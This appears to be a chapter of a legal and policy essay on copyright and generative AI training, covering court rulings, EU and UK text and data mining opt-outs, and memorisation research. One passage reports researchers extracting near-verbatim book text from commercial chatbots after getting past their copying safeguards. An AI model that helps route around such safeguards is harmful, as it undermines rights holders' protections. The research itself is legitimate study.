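In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training was highly transformative and a fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy. Building a permanent library of pirated books was not, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books.

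Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the authors' books. He still found the training fair because the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing passage. He wrote that the case would be different if users had received one. On that reasoning, an American court could find that the weights contain a copy and that the copy is lawful.

Two days later his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract text got no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, which Chhabria rejected as circular. He was much more interested in market dilution, an argument they had barely made. On this theory, a model trained on books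 can produce an endless supply of competing books, so that people buy fewer of the originals, even if none of the new books copies an old one. Chhabria thought this could matter a great deal for, say, ordinary romance or spy novels. The authors had no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won, but he added that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal.

The US Copyright Office, whose opinions do not bind courts, had taken a similar view six weeks earlier in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). It said that training for research or analysis was likely to be fair, but that copying vast numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with them went beyond fair use, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm, though it admitted that no court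 had yet ruled on it. Unlike Chhabria, it thought lost licence fees should count wherever a market for training licences exists or is feasible.

Much of the image litigation may depend on market dilution, since a generator's output usually doesn't resemble any single photograph closely enough to infringe. Supporters of the theory point out that section 107 refers to the effect "of the use" on the market. They argue that the use is the copying for training, and that one of its effects is a large supply of cheap pictures. Opponents reply that copyright has never protected anyone from competition by works that do not copy theirs. A painter may study a rival's canvases and then take all the rival's customers. Chhabria answered the comparison with schoolchildren by saying that no child can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort. That shows that the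 harm is larger, but not that copyright is meant to prevent it. The wording of the statute is the better argument for dilution, though no appeals court has yet tested it in a case about generative AI.

The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training dealt with a different kind of system, a legal search tool. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built it to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS paid a contractor for thousands of legal questions and answers, which lawyers had written while consulting the headnotes, and trained its tool on them. The tool responded to a user's question with a list of judgments and did not display the headnotes.

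In September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Dave Hansen, the non-profit's executive director, thinks she misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence is an obvious candidate for merger. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the court thought familiar rules settled the dispute because ROSS had used the material to build a direct competitor. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI and left open how fair use applies there. The decision does defeat the broad argument that copying cannot infringe if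 it happens only during training and users never see the result.

None of these rulings is about images. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* concern books, and *ROSS* concerns legal summaries. Alsup's reasoning applies only partly to image generators. A language model trained on novels can also write computer code and answer letters, while an image generator trained on pictures makes pictures, so its purpose is closer to that of the works it learned from. Image plaintiffs also tend to complain about outputs, which the *Bartz* plaintiffs did not. But most of Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from web pages that anyone could open, so Alsup's ruling on pirate libraries may not help photographers much.

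### The American image cases

*Andersen v. Stability AI*, the oldest of the image suits, began in January 2023, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the image-generation companies Stability AI and Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint that October, partly because two of the three artists had not registered their copyrights. In August 2024 he let an amended complaint go ahead. It added more artists as plaintiffs and Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant.

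Orrick found both copyright claims plausible, including the claim that the model is itself an infringing copy. The artists had quoted a boast by Stability's then chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so Orrick did not decide what the file contains. The summary-judgment hearing, at which the court could decide on fair use without a trial, was last listed for February 2027.

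Getty Images sued Stability in California as well as in England. In the California case, Getty alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs, and in April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let the copyright claim and several trademark claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal*, 2026). The photography company Evox has since sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures of cars, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Both companies own large, well-catalogued collections, so they can identify their works in a dataset far more easily than an individual photographer can.

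Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios compared Midjourney's images with their own characters, including Darth Vader, Shrek and the Minions. American law protects a distinctive character as well as the frames in which it appears, so a new picture of Darth Vader in a supermarket can infringe even if no such picture was in the training data. The studios can therefore sue over outputs without proving that the model memorised any one image. Midjourney argues that its training is fair use. No judge has ruled on that defence in any of these image cases, and the studios could win on outputs even if a judge accepted it for training.

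### Training in another country

Getty's English case ended up resting on the second claim because Getty dropped the first, which concerned training. British copyright law covers only copying done in the United Kingdom. Stability is based in London, and in 2023 the judge allowed the training claim to go to trial because evidence of work done in Britain might still turn up. None did, and Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025. It also dropped its copyright claim over the generator's outputs after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

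A developer can therefore train a model where the law is lenient, or where nobody is likely to sue, and offer the finished product in Britain. Getty's remaining argument was that Stability had imported an infringing article. If that argument fails, a photographer has no copyright claim in Britain over training done entirely abroad and has to sue where the computers were, as Getty is doing in California.

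GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, sued Suno in a Munich court. Suno is an American company whose program generates songs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported in July 2026 that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, gives the court's reasoning, based on a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The judges held that German law on collecting societies allowed them to hear a claim about copying in the United States. They applied American law to it and devoted some 30 pages to fair use. They found that Suno did not have lawful access to the songs because it had taken them from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions.

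If other courts follow the Munich court, training abroad will no longer protect a developer from being sued in Europe. But the Munich court based its jurisdiction on a rule for collecting societies, which would not help an individual photographer. It also applied the law of the place where the training happened. If American courts decide that training on scraped pictures is fair use, a German court that takes this approach would presumably have to accept the same result.

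### Is the model itself a copy?

British law treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this definition because making them involved copying, and did not claim that they stored its photographs. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be a purely electronic file, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy and that the weights had never stored Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about generated images that showed versions of its watermarks.

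The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026, the week Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and had not given judgment by early December. Even a win for Getty would not settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because the claim about training is no longer in the case.

A week after the High Court's judgment, a German court reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records that the lyrics were in the training data. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, it returned large parts of them with some changes. The lawyers had switched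 off web search in the custom versions of the chatbot, so the words must have come from the model.

The Munich court held that the model's weights were a reproduction under German law, because the lyrics were fixed in them and anyone could make the lyrics appear by asking. It did not matter that nobody could point to a separate record of a song inside the model. It found that the German exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble the training data, but not the copies that remained in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the questions were too simple to have provoked them. It ordered OpenAI to stop infringing or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to disclose its revenue from the lyrics. OpenAI's appeal is before the higher court in Munich.

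In the Suno case the same Munich court compared a model to a JPEG or an MP3, formats that discard some information and still count as copies. According to The Freelance, this directly contradicts the English ruling. The two courts disagree about whether a work spread across millions of weights can be a copy, but they also had different facts. The Munich judges had lyrics that a model reproduced on request, while the English judge had no evidence that Getty's photographs could be recovered from the weights, and Getty had not based its case on recovering them. A photographer who could make Stable Diffusion reproduce her picture would have a much better case in London than Getty had, though the judgment gives her little encouragement.

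The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on EU copyright law, now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In an opinion given on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and press publishers' right covers only online use, which does not include training.

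Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that training involves reproducing works, as *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) had argued it may. He nevertheless considers it generally lawful under the EU's text and data mining exception, which rights holders can opt out of. He treats the finished model and training outside the EU as separate questions, and warns that some of his views on matters the case does not strictly raise are provisional. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers relying on the exception must have lawful access, so they may not take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. Alsup and the Munich judges in the Suno case also ruled against developers over how they had obtained the works.

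Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) focuses on the rest of the opinion, which concerns answers that Gemini writes from articles it fetches when a user asks a question. Szpunar thinks these answers can infringe if they reuse an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Reporting the same facts in other words is allowed. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations.

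### How much do models memorise?

Whether a model's weights are a copy of its training images depends on what a machine can get out of them. An image generator like Stable Diffusion is too small to contain its whole training set. Its file is 3.44 gigabytes and it was trained on some 3 billion pictures, which leaves a little more than one byte per picture, while one coloured pixel normally takes three. The comparison with JPEGs therefore fails for the collection as a whole, because a folder of JPEGs contains something of every picture in it. It can still hold for particular pictures if the model uses far more than its average capacity on them.

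Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that image models can reproduce pictures from their training data. They took the 350,000 pictures repeated most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. A normal caption gives 500 different images, so they looked for captions that kept producing almost the same one and compared the results with the training data. They found 94 near-copies by a strict numerical measure, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. Most of these pictures had appeared in the data at least 100 times.

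The 109 near-copies amount to about 3 in 10,000 of the pictures that the researchers thought most likely to be reproduced. Captions for the 10,000 most unusual pictures produced no near-copies from Stable Diffusion, but the same method produced three out of 500 from Google's Imagen, all of pictures that appeared only once in its training data. Repetition is therefore the main cause of memorisation, though not the only one. Developers can remove repeated pictures before training, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2 in 2022, so the count for an early Stable Diffusion model can't be assumed to hold for later models.

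Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain why most pictures are not memorised. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, they trained small image generators on sets of different sizes. A model begins to produce good new images at a time τ_gen and begins to reproduce training images at a later time τ_mem. As the number of training images, n, grows, τ_gen stays about the same while τ_mem increases in proportion to n. Doubling the data thus roughly doubles the time before copying begins, and a developer who stops training between the two times gets a generator that makes new pictures. The experiments used small, low-resolution images of faces and did not test any commercial system. A picture that appears hundreds of times in the data is in effect part of a much smaller set, which fits what Carlini and colleagues found.

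Memorised images are also hard to remove. Some researchers had reported that switching off a few parts of the network stopped Stable Diffusion from reproducing particular pictures. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) recovered such pictures by slightly changing the numerical form in which the prompt enters the network. The images were still recoverable from the weights, even though the original captions no longer produced them. Blocking certain prompts may therefore prevent infringing outputs, but it does not change the answer if a court asks whether a machine can get the work out.

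The most detailed measurements concern books, because text is easier to compare exactly. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, split each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave a model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. A passage counted as memorised if that probability was above 50 percent, which requires an average of about 98.6 percent for each token. By this test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel but only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff against Meta.

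Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested commercial systems with filters against copying. After getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they extracted about 96 percent of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 percent without any such workaround. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 percent. Chhabria's finding that Llama could reproduce only some 50 words of the plaintiffs' books is weak evidence about books in general, since most of the thirteen authors are far less widely quoted online than J. K. Rowling.

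The second claim must therefore be made separately for each work, and it favours owners whose works appear widely online. A film studio has a good chance of finding its posters in a model. An illustrator whose drawing appeared once, on her own website, probably has no claim about the weights, however much the drawing contributed to training, and has to rely on the first claim.

### Why style is not protected

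Many illustrators object most to generated pictures in their style, which users can often get by typing an artist's name. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but not style, ideas, methods or techniques. The first person to paint haystacks in dabs of broken colour could not stop others from doing the same. If style were property, illustrators would need permission from everyone whose work had shaped theirs.

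Copying a style can be hard to distinguish from copying a picture. In 1976 *The New Yorker* published Saul Steinberg's cover of Manhattan with the rest of the world shrinking behind it, and Columbia Pictures later used a similar view in a film poster. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York judge ruled for Steinberg because the poster's artist had copied particular buildings, their details and the arrangement of the street. The poster's sketchy style alone would not have infringed. A generated picture in Steinberg's style that showed a different city from a different angle would probably be lawful.

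American law applies a stricter version of this rule to speech. The owner of a recording can stop people from copying its actual sounds, but section 114(b) of the Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates them. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors sued a company that had sold synthetic versions of their voices, and a New York judge held that the imitations did not infringe copyright in their recordings. He allowed their claims under New York's laws on the use of a person's likeness to proceed. A narrator can therefore have a copyright claim over the copying of her recordings for training but not over the resulting synthetic voice.

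Someone who objects to imitation may still use copyright indirectly. If a developer copied 300 of an illustrator's drawings so that its model could produce drawings like hers, the copying is the alleged infringement, and the imitations are evidence of harm under the fourth fair use factor. Market dilution matters most to individual artists in cases like this. The theory would not give them a right in their style, since another illustrator could still learn to draw like them by looking at published drawings.

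### What a licence settles

Where fair use applies, the fourth premise of the first claim is false. A valid licence that covers training makes the third premise false, so the claim then fails whether or not a court finds fair use.

The second claim needs a more carefully drafted licence. In the Suno case, the Munich judges found four separate infringements: copying for training, copying through memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing outputs. A licence limited to "training" might cover only the first. A developer that wants to release its weights for download would need permission to distribute any works the weights contain in every country where people can download them. A licence covering all four acts would also end the claim about the weights, for as long as the licence lasts.

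A licence would settle the copyright claim only for the works the licensor controls. Getty's 12.3 million items, for example, make up only about 0.4 percent of Stability's training data. Agreements with the ten largest picture agencies would leave out most of the personal websites, shops and blogs in the dataset, and their owners would have the same claims as before.

A licence also does nothing for people whose complaint was never about unlicensed copying, such as Rentz and Nolan in the case of Getty's portrait. An illustrator whose publisher sells training rights to her drawings may have to compete with a model that draws like her, and copyright gives her no claim against it because the copying was lawful. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in *Like Company* warns of a similar outcome on a larger scale. The society, a group of copyright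 scholars, fears that a hasty ruling could push Europe into an economy of licences in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators' consent and share of the revenue remain unsettled.

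## Opt-outs: treating silence as permission

Developers have to find owners to license their work, but not under an opt-out rule, where the owner has to act first. The European Union adopted such a rule in 2019, and the British government later tried to introduce one.

### The two European exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive, as quoted by Szpunar, defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends.

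Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research. Rights holders can't opt out, and a contract term that forbids this mining is unenforceable.

Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, for any purpose including profit, unless the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner" (quoted in Gauci 2025, *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*). For works published online, the directive's example of an appropriate manner is a machine-readable one. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* says this can mean metadata or a website's terms and conditions. Section 44b of Germany's Copyright Act is stricter, giving a reservation for an online work no effect unless it is machine-readable.

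Only a rights holder can object. Getty could reserve the rights in its portrait of Christopher Nolan, but Rentz, who took it, could not.

Article 4 may not cover training itself. Szpunar thinks it generally does, but in the case about song lyrics in ChatGPT, LG München I held that it does not cover the copying done during training, because that copying does more than prepare for analysis. If the court is right, a developer in Germany who respected every opt-out would still need licences for the training step.

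### One photograph, downloaded in 2021

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued LAION over its work on the LAION-5B dataset. To filter the links it had taken from Common Crawl, LAION had to download each picture and use software to compare it with its caption, according to the Federal Court of Justice's account in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

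The software was CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how closely the lists agree, with 1 as a perfect match. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28, which excluded most of the more than 50 billion candidates.

In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* notes that the ban also appeared in the website's source code, again in ordinary language.

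The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, holding that LAION was a research organisation and that the research exception covered the download. It did not need to rule on the general exception, but it suggested that Kneschke would have won on that point because language models can understand a ban written in plain words.

The Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed his appeal in December 2025 and relied on both exceptions. It reasoned that comparing a picture with its caption is already an analysis that yields information about whether the two match, so it did not have to decide whether later training also counts as mining. According to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the agency's ban counted as Kneschke's own because he sold his pictures through the agency. But the ban was not machine-readable, which requires that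 software can interpret a reservation well enough to leave the work alone automatically. Kneschke had not shown that programs in 2021 could do this with an agency's terms of use.

The court agreed with the lower court that building the dataset counted as research, because it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. Companies could use the dataset too, but none had a decisive influence over LAION. Kneschke would therefore have lost even with a perfect machine-readable ban, because nobody can opt out of the research exception. LAION also owes him no payment, and heise online's *AI Training* reports that the court attributed this to the legislature's choice.

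Critics of this result say that a non-profit can collect what a company could not and then hand it to the company. This worry applies less to LAION-5B, because Stability still had to download the pictures itself. A commercial developer doing so in Germany would need the general exception and would have to respect any valid reservation. The worry is stronger when a non-profit gives companies the pictures or recordings themselves.

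The ruling on plain language may already be out of date. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the copyright policy expert Paul Keller, notes that the court judged the technology of 2021. Keller doubts that it would decide the same way about a download in 2025. LAION had argued that software must find, understand and classify a ban without risk of error, a standard that even a good language model may fail. According to Keller, courts in other countries have differed. An Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice, while a Danish court accepted a ban in a publicly accessible web policy. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar would accept terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand them.

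*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined C4, a large collection of web text. It found that robots.txt files, the usual machine-readable signal, fully barred about 5 percent of the collection, while websites' terms of service restricted about 45 percent. Most of these objections therefore count only if the law recognizes opt-outs written in plain language.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Its presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION's software compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of mining. The German statute favours LAION here because it defines mining as the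 analysis of "one or more" works.

Koch also said that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the judges as poised to do so. They had not announced a decision by early December, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives the date for it as 17 December 2026. If the judges refer the case, Kneschke will wait much longer for a final ruling.

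### The tools and who honours them

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website, where the site owner lists crawlers by name and the folders they should not visit. It dates from 1994, when the main concern was search engines overloading small servers. It cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it.

Since 2023 the large developers have published names that site owners can block, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's crawler. Blocking Google-Extended tells Google not to train its Gemini models on pages that its search crawler collects anyway. An owner who wanted to refuse everyone had to keep up with a growing list of names. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single shared instruction, and that an Anthropic engineer wrote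 that the company had begun to build support for it. The instruction controls how the companies use content, not whether their crawlers may fetch it (TechRadar, *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*).

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that support for the token is voluntary and that the companies have given different timetables. Some people who have already objected will have to do so again, because from 1 March 2027 Microsoft will no longer treat two older page settings, NoArchive and NoCache, as a refusal, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Midjourney and Stability AI, the main defendants in the American image cases, are not among the four companies.

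Robots.txt also fits image datasets badly. The file applies to one web host, and many sites store their pictures on another. Blocking Common Crawl today does not remove the image addresses it has already published. Many researchers download pictures from lists of links with img2dataset, which looks instead for a "noai" or "noimageai" label that a server can send with each file. It skips labelled pictures by default, but users can turn the check off.

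Spawning, a company founded by artists and technologists, built tools for people without a website. In 2022 it launched Have I Been Trained, which let anyone search LAION-5B for a picture, and a registry where they could ask to have it excluded. Stability promised to respect the registry when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the registry listed about 80 million works, most of them submitted by platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. Kneschke found his pictures with the search tool and asked LAION to remove them. LAION's lawyers replied that there was nothing to remove, since the dataset held only links, and billed him nearly €900 for an unjustified claim.

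The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, to respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals, not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and to give rights holders an address for complaints. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission counts large text-to-image models as general-purpose, but not models that do one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, so the duty may never apply to many speech developers.

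In draft guidance, the European Data Protection Board told AI developers to avoid sites that block scrapers with robots.txt, ai.txt (a format Spawning proposed) or a CAPTCHA test, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*.

Opt-out signals have multiplied, but there is little agreement about what they mean. Keller counts at least half a dozen competing schemes. He edits the draft vocabulary at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. By December 2025 that draft defined only two terms, neither close to consensus. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission written shortly before the four companies' announcement, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect the existing tools. In *Copyright & AI*, published on a technology lobby's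 website, Wham (2026) argues that the Commission should leave the matter to international standards bodies, because mandating ineffective mechanisms would make AI development harder and more expensive.

Makers of speech and video often publish on platforms where they cannot edit robots.txt. YouTube is the largest source of audio in several speech collections. Since December 2024, it has allowed other companies to train on a creator's videos only if the creator switches on a setting, though this does not stop scrapers that ignore the site's rules. Google, which owns YouTube, trains on videos under the platform's general terms and offers no equivalent setting.

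### Five copies of one photograph

Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse appears on five websites: the photographer's own, an agency's, a magazine's, a tourist board's, and a blog that copied it without asking. Each site reserves rights with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

Under an opt-out by location, a crawler checks each address separately and skips the copies on sites that object. A photograph posted on five sites stays out of the dataset only if all five object. Under an opt-out by work, one valid objection excludes every copy.

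| Sites that reserve rights | Chance | Opt-out by location | Opt-out by work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | Used | Used |
| One to four | 93.8% | Used | Excluded |
| All five | 3.1% | Excluded | Excluded |

Getting site owners to reserve rights more often helps less than one might expect. If each of the five sites did so with probability 0.9, all five would do so only 59 percent of the time. Keeping the picture out 95 percent of the time would require a probability of about 0.99 at each site. The photographer controls only one site. Even if she always reserves rights there, she has a 1 in 16 chance of keeping the picture out if the other four each do so half the time.

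Real websites' opt-out decisions are not independent. If one hosting company set the same default for all five sites, the chance of complete protection would rise to one half. Copies on abandoned blogs lower that chance because nobody is there to object.

Article 4 can be read either way. It refers to works whose use the rights holder has reserved, which suggests that an opt-out applies to the work wherever it appears. On that reading, the photographer's objection on her own site also covers the copy on the blog. But a crawler that visits the blog reads only the blog's robots.txt, and the blogger is not the rights holder. A developer could therefore obey every robots.txt file its crawler read and still train on a photograph whose owner had made a clear machine-readable objection.

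An opt-out that covers a work wherever it appears needs a way to recognise copies. A registry can store a fingerprint of each picture, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file, and a developer can compare every download with the list. Heavy cropping can defeat the match, and two tourists who photograph a lighthouse from the same spot may produce similar codes. The registry would also have to check that the person objecting owns the picture, or anyone could withdraw a rival's catalogue. Creative Commons has proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. Spawning's registry worked largely from links and web domains, so it could miss copies posted elsewhere.

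Recordings are easier to match than photographs, since music-identification apps already recognise a recording from a few seconds of sound. Matching would protect a narrator's audiobook on every site that hosts it, but not other recordings of the same voice.

### Sora 2 and the British consultation

Shortly before OpenAI released Sora 2, its video generator, on 30 September 2025, it told film studios and talent agencies that their characters could appear in users' videos unless they objected. It did not plan to accept a blanket refusal for a whole catalogue. Users could generate a living person's likeness, however, only if that person had agreed to it.

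Videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu spread within hours. On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that rights holders would get more detailed control over characters, similar to the opt-in rule for likenesses, and that OpenAI hoped to share revenue with them. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the studios'. Later that month CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy group whose members include Studio Ghibli, wrote that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a later chance to object does not excuse infringement. But Japan has a broad exception for machine analysis, so CODA's argument is stronger for the videos than for training.

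Altman's change concerned which characters users could generate, not which films OpenAI had trained on, but it is still relevant to opt-outs in general. The studios had advance notice, which independent cartoonists did not get. They also knew which characters they owned and could object at once, yet even they thought it unfair that the work of objecting fell to them.

British law has allowed mining since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. In June 2022 the government proposed allowing it for any purpose, with no opt-out, but dropped the plan in early 2023 after musicians and publishers protested. In December 2024 a new government opened a consultation, preferring a European-style exception with an opt-out and rules requiring developers to disclose more about their training data. More than 11,500 people and organisations replied. Of those who used the online form, 88 percent wanted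 developers to need a licence in every case, and 3 percent backed the government's preferred option. Respondents were not a random sample of the public, and artists campaigned vigorously over the consultation, so the results are better evidence of how creators feel than of what most people think.

After a long dispute in the House of Lords, Parliament required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI. When it appeared in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The opt-out remains law in the EU, but a study for the European Parliament has called for it to be overhauled, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright*.

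### Is silence permission?

Defenders of opt-outs sometimes argue that people who have not objected have agreed:

1. Rights holders know that developers may train on their work, and they can refuse at little cost.
2. Someone who knows about a use, can easily refuse it and says nothing has accepted it.
3. Most rights holders have said nothing.
4. So most rights holders have accepted training.

Silence can be real agreement. In a 1976 article on tacit consent, the philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. Simmons says this works because everyone knows the chairman is asking for their agreement, there is a clear period for objecting, and objecting is easy and does the objector little harm.

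LAION's downloads in 2021 met none of these conditions well. Nobody told the photographers. Germany's opt-out rule had come into force only that June, and a site that blocked all crawlers would also have disappeared from search results. The situation has improved since then, but more for news publishers with technical staff than for individual makers. Liu and colleagues, in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about the file or could not edit it on the services that hosted their work. The first premise is therefore false for many of the people the argument is about.

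Photographers' silence is also poor evidence of what they want. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries. In Austria, where people are donors unless they object, the effective rate was over 99 percent. In Germany, where people have to sign up, it was 12 percent. The two neighbours are unlikely to differ that much in their views on donation, so people who never got round to filling in a form must account for much of the gap. If training required an opt-in, most photographers would probably say nothing as well, and nobody would conclude that they had all refused.

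A better defence is that the law has to choose a default for people who say nothing, whether or not their silence means agreement, and that allowing use takes less work. If asking permission took one minute per picture, doing so for LAION-5B would take 97.5 million hours, or about 54,000 years of full-time work. If ten million site owners instead each spent half an hour setting up an opt-out, the total would be under 3,000 years. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, makes a similar case against requiring a licence for every item, but adds that an opt-out works only if the signals are standardised and machine-readable.

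The calculation favours the opt-out, but the two rules place the burden on different people. Under an opt-in, it falls on the developer, who expects to profit. Under an opt-out, it falls on people who receive nothing for their half hour, and it grows each time a company changes its signals. Biga acknowledges that this is a trade-off and that no rule gives both sides the most they could get. The less burdensome default can be the right one, but it also has to be justified on grounds of fairness.

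Orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find, are the best examples in favor of treating silence as permission. If training required permission, no one could lawfully use an anonymous snapshot from a closed photo-sharing site, and the owner would gain nothing from its exclusion. But an owner nobody can find probably doesn't know about the opt-out, so the case for using orphan works depends on the owner losing little. That is plausible for one snapshot in a training set of billions, but less so for several hours of one person's speech.

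Research has a separate justification, because scientists need to examine the same data to check one another's results, and that is hard when a dataset shrinks whenever someone objects. This supports the lack of an opt-out in Article 3 but does little to justify commercial training under Article 4.

Objections can also come too late. Someone who learned of LAION-5B through Spawning's search tool in 2022 could object only to future copying, because Stability had already released its first model. Removing work from a trained model is a separate technical problem.

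### What an ideal opt-out would answer

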